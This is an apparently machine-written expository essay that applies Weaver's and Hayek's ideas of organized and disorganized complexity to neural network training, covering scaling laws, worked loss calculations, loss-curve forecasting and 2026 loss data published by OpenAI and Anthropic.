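# Organized and disorganized complexity, and where neural network training falls

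## What did Weaver and Hayek mean by organized and disorganized complexity?

Organized and disorganized complexity are two kinds of scientific problem that the American mathematician Warren Weaver introduced in *Science and Complexity* (1948). A problem of disorganized complexity has very many parts that each behave erratically, like the molecules of a gas, but statistics works on it because the averages over all the parts are regular. A problem of organized complexity also has many parts, but the outcome depends on the connections between them, as in a living cell or an economy, so averages are not enough to predict it. The economist Friedrich Hayek took up the distinction in the 1960s and again in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). He concluded that where complexity is organized, scientists can often predict what kind of structure will appear but not its details.

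Neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, seem to present both kinds of problem. As developers build larger networks and train them on more data, the average error falls along a smooth curve, with a regularity like that of death rates in an insurer's tables. A particular network's behavior in a given situation is much harder to predict, and depends on how millions or billions of adjustable numbers work together. It is therefore an open question whether training is a case of disorganized complexity, like a gas, or organized complexity, like a cell, and the answer may differ for the error and the behavior. Neither Weaver nor Hayek wrote about trained networks, so applying their categories requires first understanding what they meant by them.

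### Weaver's three kinds of problem

Weaver wrote about complexity as a funder of research. According to Rees (1987), in *Warren Weaver*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, he taught mathematics at the University of Wisconsin and had a lifelong enthusiasm for probability. In 1932 he became director for the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation, a large American charity. Until then, the Rockefeller boards had given the physical sciences nearly four times as much as biology, counting only grants for a specific field. Weaver persuaded the trustees to turn to biology, and by the time he retired in 1959 his program had granted roughly ninety million dollars. In a longer version of the essay, published in the Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1958*, he wrote that the decision to fund biology was based on this view of how science had advanced. His work as a funder helps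 explain why he defined each kind of problem by the tools that work on it, since a funder wants to know which tools those are.

Weaver associated the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries with what he called problems of simplicity, in which one quantity depends on one other, or at most on three or four. For example, the pressure of a gas depends on its volume, and the current in a wire depends on the voltage. Weaver claimed only that a physicist can neglect any other influences on the pressure and still describe it with useful accuracy. In *If, and, If So, How?*, a commentary on the essay, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman lists the steps that physicists have followed since Newton: choose the relevant variables, write laws of motion for them, fix the boundary conditions, specify the starting state, and solve the equations for the resulting path. Weaver credited this kind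 of science with the telephone, the airplane and the hydroelectric plant.

Weaver used billiards to explain the next kind of problem, disorganized complexity. Classical mechanics can predict the motion of one ball on a table very well, but two or three balls are surprisingly harder. With ten or fifteen, the problem becomes unmanageable because following every ball in detail takes too much work, even though the theory of how one ball strikes another still holds. (A modern computer can follow fifteen balls, so this limit has moved since 1948, though small errors in the starting positions still grow with every collision.) With millions of balls on a larger table, the problem becomes easier again. Nobody can trace the path of a particular ball, but a physicist can calculate how many balls per second hit a given stretch of rail on average, how far a ball usually rolls before another one hits it,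 and how many impacts a ball has each second on average.

This is disorganized complexity, in which the number of variables is very large, each variable behaves erratically or in an unknown way, and the system as a whole still has orderly average properties. Weaver's other main example was life insurance. An insurer has no idea when any one customer will die, but it stays solvent because it has dependable knowledge of how often deaths occur. Physicists have an exact theory of a collision between two billiard balls, whereas nobody has a theory of the chain of accidents that kills a healthy man. Weaver thought the insurance example important because the statistics work equally well without such a theory.

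Weaver added that the method becomes more precise as the number of variables increases. He gave no formula, but the standard calculation for the insurer shows what this means. Suppose each of *n* customers has the same probability *p* of dying within the year, and no death has any bearing on another. The company should expect *np* deaths. The typical deviation from that number, the standard deviation, is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), and dividing by the expected number gives the relative error:

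√((1 − *p*) / (*np*))

The percentage error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. If *p* is 1 percent, a company with a hundred customers expects one death and can easily be wrong by 100 percent. With ten thousand customers the typical error is about 10 percent, and with a million it is about 1 percent.

All of this assumes that the deaths are independent, because adding elements improves precision only to the extent that the elements vary independently. If every pair of deaths has a small correlation ρ, perhaps because the customers live in one city and can catch the same disease, the relative error stops shrinking at about √(ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*), however many policies the company sells. When *p* is 1 percent, a correlation of one in ten thousand keeps the error from falling below about 10 percent.

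Weaver demonstrated this by rearranging the balls. Someone lines them all up in a row parallel to one side of the table and starts them moving at exactly right angles to the row. The balls never hit one another, and they hit only two of the four rails. There are still millions of balls, but the formulas for average collisions no longer apply, because they hold only when positions and motions are, in Weaver's word, "helter-skelter".

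The row of balls is a problem of simplicity repeated millions of times, not an example of organized complexity. Each ball runs back and forth between two rails, so anyone who can calculate the motion of one can calculate the motion of them all. Weaver concluded only that the table was no longer disorganized. A failure of statistics therefore doesn't by itself show that a system is an example of organized complexity.

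The billiard table also shows that Weaver was sorting problems rather than objects. Statistics can help a physicist find the rate at which millions of balls hit the rail, but not the path of one ball, so the same table can present different kinds of problem. Weaver said something close to this about biology in the 1958 version, writing that the life sciences contain many separable problems of the two simpler kinds but are in essence about organized complexity.

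### Organization rather than number

Weaver wrote that problems of organized complexity often involve a considerable number of variables, but that what marks them is organization. The 1958 text puts this more bluntly, calling the fact that the variables are all interrelated "much more important than the mere number". Weaver also described a "great middle region" between two variables and two billion that science had left untouched, and the phrase has encouraged readers to take organized complexity to mean just a medium number of variables. The introduction to a later reprint, *Science and complexity*, arranges the problems this way, with few variables at one end, numerous variables at the other, and organized complexity "in the middle", though Weaver had called that picture a tempting oversimplification.

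Weaver's many examples of organized complexity include why an evening primrose opens when it does, why salt water fails to quench thirst, what a gene is, what sets the price of wheat, and how to explain the conduct of a labor union. The most useful example comes from chemistry. Two substances can have molecules with exactly the same atoms, arranged as mirror images of each other, and one is a poison while the other is harmless. Since the atoms are the same, the difference has to lie in their arrangement. The price of wheat similarly depends on many factors that affect one another in complicated but nonrandom ways. Weaver wrote that explaining the union's conduct requires something more than "the mathematics of averages".

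In the longer version, Weaver also explains the difference in terms of dissectability. A watchmaker can learn a good deal about a watch's spring by removing it and studying it on the bench. A physiologist can also study a heart removed from an animal, but the range of useful studies is much narrower because so much of what a heart does depends on the body around it.

Weaver wrote that science must learn to deal with problems of organized complexity over the next fifty years, and he saw two promising signs, both from the Second World War. One was the electronic computer, which he expected to make harder calculations possible and to prompt new methods of analysis. The other was the use of mixed teams in British and American operations groups, which combined mathematicians and engineers with physiologists and psychologists. Two notable members of the British teams were an endocrinologist and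 an X-ray crystallographer. The groups worked on questions such as whether Atlantic convoys should be large or small, whether they should zigzag or run straight, and how far to trust a lookout who was tired, seasick or bored. Weaver claimed only that they had tackled certain problems of organized complexity and got useful answers.

Later researchers built some of the tools he asked for. *Disconnected, fragmented, or united?* (2015), a review of network science, treats that field as a direct response to his essay. A network here is a mathematical record of which elements a system contains and which of them interact, information that an average discards. The review adds that the study of organized complexity developed through separate efforts that are hard to reconcile, so no single method does for organized problems what statistics did for the gas.

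### Hayek's complex phenomena

Hayek, who spent much of his career arguing against central planning, used the distinction for a different purpose, to work out what economists could honestly claim to predict. His main statement is the 1964 essay "The Theory of Complex Phenomena". When he wrote it, he knew Weaver's essay only in the abbreviated *American Scientist* version of 1948. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he cited the fuller 1958 text and changed "disorganized" complexity to "unorganized" complexity.

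In the 1964 essay, Hayek measures the complexity of a kind of pattern by the smallest number of elements an instance must have to show all the attributes of that kind. Two bodies are enough to show how gravity works. Competition, an example from the lecture, produces its typical results only among a fairly large number of people, so a model with only two traders is not a model of competition. The measure applies to the smallest adequate model, not to the size of the thing being modeled. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but it is simple by Hayek's measure because a physicist can describe its pressure with a few variables. In the lecture, Hayek said that the physical sciences made their great advances where laws needed comparatively few variables, and he counted the relative frequencies of events among such variables. The number of elements therefore matters more to Hayek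 than it did to Weaver, but only as a minimum.

His definition of organized complexity is sharper than anything in Weaver. The character of an organized structure depends on the properties of its elements and on how often each kind of element occurs, and it depends as well on the manner in which the elements connect with each other. A statistician keeps a record of the properties and the frequencies and lets the connections go. For a gas this does no harm. For a sentence it would be fatal, since a count of the words cannot distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". In the 1964 essay Hayek argued that statistics copes with large numbers by treating the elements as though nothing systematic connected them, which removes the complexity instead of explaining it. (He illustrated this with a thought experiment about computers, and he made an exception for whole populations of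 complex structures of one kind.)

Hayek thought that pattern prediction was still possible. For example, a visitor might be told that he will find a rug in the study with a pattern of diamonds and meanders. He doesn't know the size, color or arrangement of the figures, but he can check the prediction as soon as he sees the room. Similarly, a mineralogist who states that the crystals of a certain mineral are hexagonal rules out many other shapes without predicting how large any one crystal will be. Hayek's most ambitious example was natural selection. Darwin's theory does not predict which species will evolve, and it permits a very wide range of outcomes, but biologists would have to give it up if horses began to give birth to foals with wings.

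Hayek insisted that pattern predictions can turn out false and so have empirical content. This mattered a great deal to him because "pattern prediction" could easily become a name for vagueness. He also admitted that such predictions are a second best that nobody likes to settle for. Their value depends on how much they exclude, which varies enormously. Predicting that a pattern will be "hexagonal" excludes a lot, while predicting that "prices will adjust" excludes rather little until someone says by how much and by when.

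The lecture gives a more everyday example, a ball game between a few people of about equal skill. A spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognize which one they are playing and know what sort of moves to expect. He can't predict the result, because he would need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. Hayek thought the spectator might know roughly which facts the result depends on, and even how each would affect it, but still have no way to get those facts.

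Hayek's central point is that prediction is limited mainly by missing facts, not missing theory. He thought a computer could derive the prediction easily enough if it were given all the facts. In a market, these are the particular things that each buyer and seller knows, and no single observer can collect them. He quoted the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who had helped write the equations for a market in equilibrium and who called it "absurd" to suppose that anyone could ascertain all the data. Hayek still thought the equations were worth having, because algebra can describe the general character of a pattern even when nobody knows the numbers. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's methodology, separates this data problem from a theory problem and argues that a science with both will make even weaker predictions.

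Weaver and Hayek agreed on the categories but drew different conclusions from them. Weaver thought organized complexity was the next problem for science to solve. Hayek thought that part of it would stay out of reach, and that people who pretended otherwise could do harm. He recommended that people who want to improve a society provide good conditions for growth, as a gardener does, rather than try to shape each part, as a craftsman does. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Weaver promised useful answers but not exact forecasts of particular events, and "large convoys do better than small ones" would count as a pattern prediction. They mainly disagree about whether the missing facts will stay missing, and the answer may differ for a cell, a market and a machine.

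In 1974 Hayek was also arguing against the theory that a government can secure full employment by keeping total spending high enough. He held that economists believed it because they could measure total spending and total employment, but couldn't measure what he considered the real cause of unemployment, a mismatch between the distribution of demand and the distribution of labor and other resources. His economics was contentious then and still is, but one can accept his definition of organized complexity without accepting his account of unemployment. His warning also has some force outside economics, because researchers tend to treat the quantities they can measure precisely as the important ones.

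### Training a neural network

A neural network is a large mathematical function. In a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, the input is text split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and the output is a probability for every token that might come next. The network computes these probabilities through many layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies the input by are adjustable and are called weights, or parameters. Developers choose the architecture (how many layers there are and what kind), but training sets the weights.

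Training needs a measure of error, and this is the loss. For a language model it is usually

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*xᵢ*)

where *N* is the number of tokens in some body of text and *p*(*xᵢ*) is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next at position *i*. If the model gave that token a probability of 1, the token contributes nothing to the loss. If it gave a probability of one quarter, the contribution is about 1.39, using natural logarithms. A model that spreads its guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8, and an untrained network starts out near such a value. The loss is an average over a very large number of separate predictions, and that is the main reason why anyone would think of Weaver's billiard table.

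Gradient descent is the procedure for lowering the loss. The computer calculates the loss on a batch of text, then calculates how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little while the others stayed fixed. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, then repeats the process with a fresh batch. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇*L*(θ), where ∇*L* is the gradient and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Practical optimizers refine this rule but keep the same idea. The direction that reduces the loss for any one weight depends on the current values of the others, so changes to the weights are not independent in the way that deaths among insured people are. It is not obvious from the rule alone whether this amounts to organization in Weaver's sense.

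The random seed is a number that fixes a training run's random choices. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied its effects in *PolyPythias*. They assembled ten training runs at each of five network sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Runs of the same size used the same code, settings and collection of English documents. Only their seeds differed, which changed the starting weights and how the documents were grouped into batches. Each run took 143,000 steps on batches of slightly more than two million tokens, or about 300 billion tokens in all. Runs like these are as close as the field comes to repeating an experiment with only chance varying. The fixed architecture, data mixture, optimizer and settings make up the recipe.

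Developers train current models in several phases. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes a sequence in which each phase starts from the weights produced by the previous one. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a massive and varied body of text. Some models then go through midtraining, which uses a smaller, more specialized mixture of data, often with more code and mathematics. Post-training comes last, uses much less data, and shapes how the model responds to questions and tasks.

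A good public example is the model that Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented in full, including its data, in *Olmo 3*. For the version with 32 billion weights, pretraining and midtraining took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine more. The stages differ more in the amount of text than in time. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the pretraining of the smaller Olmo 3 model at 5.93 trillion tokens and post-training at 45 billion, a ratio of about 130 to 1. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion, a ratio of more than 200 to 1.

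Post-training usually combines several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model continues to predict the next token, but on examples of good answers. In preference tuning, it sees pairs of answers, and the updates make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them (for instance, by checking the result of a mathematics problem), and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use these methods in different orders. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares several open models stage by stage. OLMo 2 went through fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. Apertus 1.5 had reinforcement learning before preference tuning, and one branch of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. This matters for Weaver's question because the smooth curves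 people usually mean by "the loss" describe text prediction in pretraining, while the behavior users see results from the whole sequence of training stages.

### Three tests

Neither Weaver nor Hayek left a checklist, but their definitions supply three questions that one can put to any system, a neural network included.

By Weaver's definition, a system has disorganized complexity if its averages are regular while its individual elements are erratic. Both conditions are necessary. The balls rolling in a row also have regular averages, but each ball moves regularly too, so the averages are not evidence of disorder. Applying this test to a network requires first choosing the elements, which might be the model's errors on single tokens, its individual weights, or whole training runs that differ only in their seed. A network could pass for one choice and fail for another, just as the billiard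 table poses an easy or a hopeless problem depending on what the physicist asks about it.

One test of disorganized complexity is whether precision grows with the number of elements. In a disorganized system, four times as many independent elements should cut the relative error in half. If the error stops shrinking, the elements have a common cause or some connection that was left out of the count, like the disease in the insurer's city. Larger neural networks have a lower loss, but the test concerns the scatter around the expected loss, not its level. A quantity can improve or worsen steadily with size whether or not it becomes easier to predict.

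Hayek's definition implies a test for organized complexity, which is whether the result changes when we scramble the relations between the elements but keep every element and the frequency of each kind. If we exchange the velocities of the balls at random on Weaver's disorderly table, the average number of impacts per second stays about the same. But rearranging the atoms of a harmless substance into the mirror-image molecule may produce a poison. The philosopher William Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, worked out a stricter version of the test. He called a property aggregative if the whole really is nothing more than the sum of its parts, and he set four conditions. The property must stay the same when someone rearranges the parts or swaps them for similar ones, keep its character when the system gains or loses parts, and survive taking the system apart and putting it back together. The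 parts must also not help or hinder one another in producing it. Mass very nearly meets these conditions, and few other properties do. In 2006 Wimsatt described aggregativity as the limiting case in which organization is absent, so each failure of a condition helps to detect organization. One of his examples was the genome, where the arrangement of the genes matters for how an organism develops.

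Wimsatt also held that a property can meet the conditions to a degree, and can meet them under one way of dividing up the system but not under another. The choice of parts therefore matters when scrambling a network. Suppose an experimenter randomly shuffles all the weights within one layer. The layer still contains the same numbers, so any statistical summary of their values is unchanged, but the arrangement that training produced is gone. The more the loss rises, the more the network depended on that arrangement. In a standard layer, however, moving a whole unit together with all its incoming and outgoing weights only relabels the parts, and the network computes exactly what it did before. A fair test has to separate weights that training had fitted to one another.

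## How precisely can the loss of a training run be predicted?

Weaver's insurer can say fairly well in advance how many of its customers will die next year. Developers of language models make a similar forecast about loss. They train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to work out what loss a much larger run should reach. Such a formula is a scaling law. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

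*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights (not the number of tokens, as in the definition of the loss), *D* is the number of training tokens, and *L* is the loss at the end of training. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from the small runs.

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and unlimited text. It can't be zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she put the book on the", both "table" and "shelf" are reasonable, and no model can reliably predict which one the writer chose. *E* also includes the loss from anything this type of network would fail to learn at any size, and the fit gives only the sum of these two parts.

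The second term is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights, and the third is the extra loss from having a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink. With α at about 0.35, doubling the number of weights removes about 21 percent of the second term, and halving it takes about seven times as many weights. Further progress therefore gets steadily more expensive, though at a rate that developers can calculate. (Why the terms follow power laws at all is a separate question, with several competing theories.)

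### A worked example

The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered about 240 of the original data points from one of the paper's figures and found that the published formula fitted them poorly. The published confidence intervals were also so narrow that they would have required more than 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. The cause was a fitting program that had stopped before it found the best values. The corrected formula is

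*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

Chinchilla, the model that DeepMind built to test its law, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of text. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.3478 gives about 5,915, and 482.01 divided by 5,915 is 0.0815. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.3658 gives about 27,740, and 2085.43 divided by 27,740 is 0.0752. Adding both quotients to the floor of 1.817 gives a predicted loss of 1.974.

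The same arithmetic works for other models. The middle row in this table is Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model.

| Weights | Tokens | Extra loss from limited weights | Extra loss from limited text | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Training a model with *N* weights on *D* tokens takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so Gopher and Chinchilla needed similar numbers of operations, about 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³. Gopher had four times as many weights, but its predicted loss under the scaling law is higher because it was trained on too little text for its size. DeepMind used the law to find the best balance between weights and text, about 20 tokens per weight.

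The correction also shows how a forecast can go wrong through curve fitting alone, since the old and corrected formulas describe the same experiments. With DeepMind's published constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is 1.937. With the corrected constants, it is 1.974, about 2 percent higher. The gap grows as the forecast moves away from the data. For a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, the old constants give 1.80 and the corrected ones 1.88. The old prediction is below the corrected formula's floor, which no model of any size should be able to reach.

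Even the corrected constants are individually quite uncertain. The standard error of *B* is about 1,300, against an estimate of 2,085. However, a higher β can offset a higher *B*, leaving the predicted loss almost unchanged within the range of the data. A developer can therefore trust the curve near the runs that produced it without knowing the constants well, but the errors stop canceling far outside that range.

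### Forecasting a large run from small ones

This kind of forecasting grew out of work at OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues (2020) trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights, not counting those that convert tokens into numbers. They found that loss fell as a power law in the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computing power, and some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of weights cut the loss by about 5 percent as long as there was enough text. The shape of the network, such as whether it was deep or wide, made little difference within a broad range.

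With ten times as much computing power, their law implied that a developer should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow about equally, by a factor of a little over three. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman, Jitsev and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the older result and traced the disagreement to three seemingly minor choices. The 2020 work had left out the computation in the network's last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of the smaller runs, and had not adjusted the optimizer's settings to the size of the model. Correcting all three brought the result into agreement with DeepMind's.

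The first well-known forecast of a very large run appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the floor and *b* is negative. It fitted the formula to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results from it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. On the published chart, GPT-4's final loss falls almost exactly on the predicted curve.

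OpenAI's forecast was a much harder test than fitting a line to old data, because the company had to make it before knowing the result. However, the report describes the accuracy as high but gives no figure for the error, and it covers only one run. A company also has less reason to publish a forecast that missed.

### Predicting the whole loss curve

Since then, researchers have tested predictions of the whole course of a run as well as its endpoint. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao, Wilson and colleagues (2025) trained families of networks of different sizes, including language-model-style networks that learned to predict images and chess games piece by piece. Each network got roughly the best amount of training for its size. The researchers then subtracted the floor from each loss curve, divided the remainder by its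 value at the end of the run, and plotted the result against the fraction of the run's total computation used so far. The rescaled curves for all the sizes coincided.

The Chinchilla formula helps to explain why. When a developer divides computing power between weights and text in the best way, the two extra terms stay in a fixed ratio, with α times the first equal to β times the second. Suppose we treat a run that is a fraction *x* of the way through as if it had finished on that much text. The loss above the floor, divided by its final value, is then

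(β + α*x*^(−β)) / (α + β)

The formula no longer contains the number of weights, so models of every size should follow the same curve. With the corrected constants, a model a tenth of the way through its run should be about 64 percent above its final value, and a model halfway through should be about 14 percent above it. Real curves have a different shape because developers lower the learning rate during the run, which makes the loss drop faster. In practice, a developer would therefore get the shared curve from small models rather than from this formula.

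When the learning rate declined toward the end of training, the rescaled loss curves for different model sizes differed by less than the ordinary loss curves of a single size differed between random seeds. Qiu and colleagues call this supercollapse. It is possible because part of the random variation in a run's loss persists to the end of training, so dividing by the run's own final loss cancels that part. The result means that the curve has almost the same shape at every size, but because the rescaling uses the final loss, it doesn't mean that anyone can predict a run's final loss more precisely than the variation between seeds.

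The collapse failed when the researchers scaled the learning rate or other settings badly as the models grew, so its failure is a useful warning sign. Bergsma, Zhang, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, found the same behavior in a family of practical language models whose width, depth, batch size and learning rate all changed together. They used departures from the shared curve to detect faulty runs early. They also stopped unpromising runs before the end, since an early stretch of the curve was enough to estimate the final loss.

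### Forecasting reinforcement learning

All of this concerns pretraining. Reinforcement learning has a different measure of success, usually the share of problems that the model solves, and for a long time developers had no comparable way to forecast it. Khatri, Madaan, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time on the question in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which in slightly different notation is

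*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*R*max − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*half/*C*)^*s*)

*R*₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, *R*max is the ceiling the run approaches, *C*half is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *s* sets how steep the rise is. An S-curve makes sense here because the share of problems solved can't exceed 100 percent, whereas a power law could go past that. If *s* is 1, a run has made two thirds of its eventual gain after using twice *C*half, and four fifths after using four times *C*half.

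In the main test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model and extended it to 100,000 hours. For a larger model they fitted the first 16,000 hours and extended the curve to 45,000. In both cases the later results followed the forecast closely. Three repeats of one run suggested that the estimated ceiling was uncertain by about two percentage points.

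These reinforcement learning forecasts cover a doubling or tripling of computing power in one run, a much shorter range than OpenAI's pretraining forecast for GPT-4, which extended over a factor of ten thousand. They were also tested on mathematics problems from the same collection used for training.

The study also found that small technical choices could change the ceiling. Calculating the network's last layer to more digits raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers, mostly changed how quickly a run approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, so a developer who chose by early results could pick a worse one.

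### A law for one recipe

A scaling law holds for a fixed recipe. The constants in the Chinchilla formula describe one architecture, one mixture of data, one way of setting the optimizer and one test text. A developer who changes any of these should expect different constants and has to fit them again with new small runs. The formula also assumes that all the text counted in *D* is fresh. Muennighoff, Rush, Barak and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to four passes over the same text work nearly as well as new text, but further passes add less and less. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, warned that dozens of passes over a carefully filtered collection give worse results than a larger, lower-quality collection.

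Patel and Han also measured how much recipes have changed. They took one publicly documented model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using different combinations of the two. With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer text improved results as much as a 12-fold increase in computing power, and the newer model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they equal a roughly 44-fold increase. A scaling law fitted in 2019 would not have helped predict this gain. The estimate is based on scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses were not comparable between models trained on different text. Patel and Han add that better data may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

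A lab can track this kind of progress by comparing the scaling curves of successive recipes. Davidson (2026) explains the method with invented numbers in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In the example, a 2026 model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and the scaling curve for the 2025 recipe shows that the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ to match it, so the new recipe is about three times as efficient.

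This gain may differ at another scale. In Davidson's other example, also invented, an architecture that uses only some of its weights for each token is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A new recipe can therefore change the slope of the curve as well as its height. Someone who tested the new architecture only on small models would see little benefit and might abandon it.

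### The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic published

Until late 2026, outsiders could see very little of how loss had changed at the leading companies. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) and argued that developers should adopt the same measure to inform shared safety standards. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022). OpenAI tested each model on the same sample of its own code before post-training.

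According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and had fallen to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so these figures correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. The typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token (the geometric mean) rose from 37 percent to 47 percent. Both losses are far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.82, but they aren't directly comparable with it because computer code is more repetitive than ordinary web text and the two companies divide text into tokens differently.

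*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's loss data, plotted by release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

Thirteen models are few for a fit that must estimate two slopes and the date when the slope changes. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in the AI-written article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR now estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on the fitting method. Some of the models also share a pretraining result. GPT-4o and the later o1 have the same loss of about 0.904, as The Rupture Brief notes, so o1 adds a later date to the chart without any progress in pretraining.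 Still, the change is too large to depend on exactly where the lines are drawn. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), finds it striking how little the loss changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, compared with the drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2.

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws at OpenAI. It includes Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. The two companies measure loss on different code, so the levels are not directly comparable, but the timing of any change is still informative. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than OpenAI's. This is partly because OpenAI's loss was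 rather flat before 2026, while Anthropic's was already falling.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

The break may come partly from the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact. Mowshowitz, who reports this concern, doubts it but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI acknowledges having only a small amount of held-out code. A small sample is less of a problem here than in an opinion poll, because OpenAI tested every model on the same code. An unusually easy sample would lower every model's loss, so it would change the differences between models much less than the losses themselves.

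A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could distort the graph more. GPT-4o introduced a new tokenizer, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for it. Suppose the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code exactly as well as before then has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token rises from, say, 0.90 to 0.947. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the older rate. This error could make the loss appear to fall more slowly before 2026 than it did, but it would not explain the fast decline since February unless the measurement changed again around then.

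Newer models could also have improved more on the test sample than on other text. For example, if OpenAI trained its recent models on a larger share of code similar to its own, their loss on this sample would fall more than their loss on novels or news. Measuring the same models' loss per character, instead of per token, on several kinds of text would largely settle both questions.

Another explanation is delayed scaling. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's fit. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated, and then did several larger training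 runs with computing power it already had. gw treats this as the default explanation unless there is a better one, and doesn't claim to know that it is true.

The remaining explanation is that researchers are finding better methods faster than they used to. This overlaps with gw's account, since two years of accumulated research also consists of better methods. But if OpenAI was working through a backlog, the decline should slow once the backlog is used up, whereas the fast decline could continue if the rate of discovery has increased, perhaps because AI systems now do part of the research. Mowshowitz leans toward continued acceleration.

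A backlog at OpenAI can explain why its loss was flat and then dropped, but it can't explain a faster decline at Anthropic. If Anthropic's loss really did start to fall faster too, the cause was probably more general, such as more computing power or better methods across the industry. Since Anthropic's change is less clear, the most plausible explanation is that a good part of OpenAI's break came from catching up on the backlog, and some of the rest from a wider acceleration. We can't tell from the published data how much each contributed.

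### Forecasts by computing power and forecasts by date

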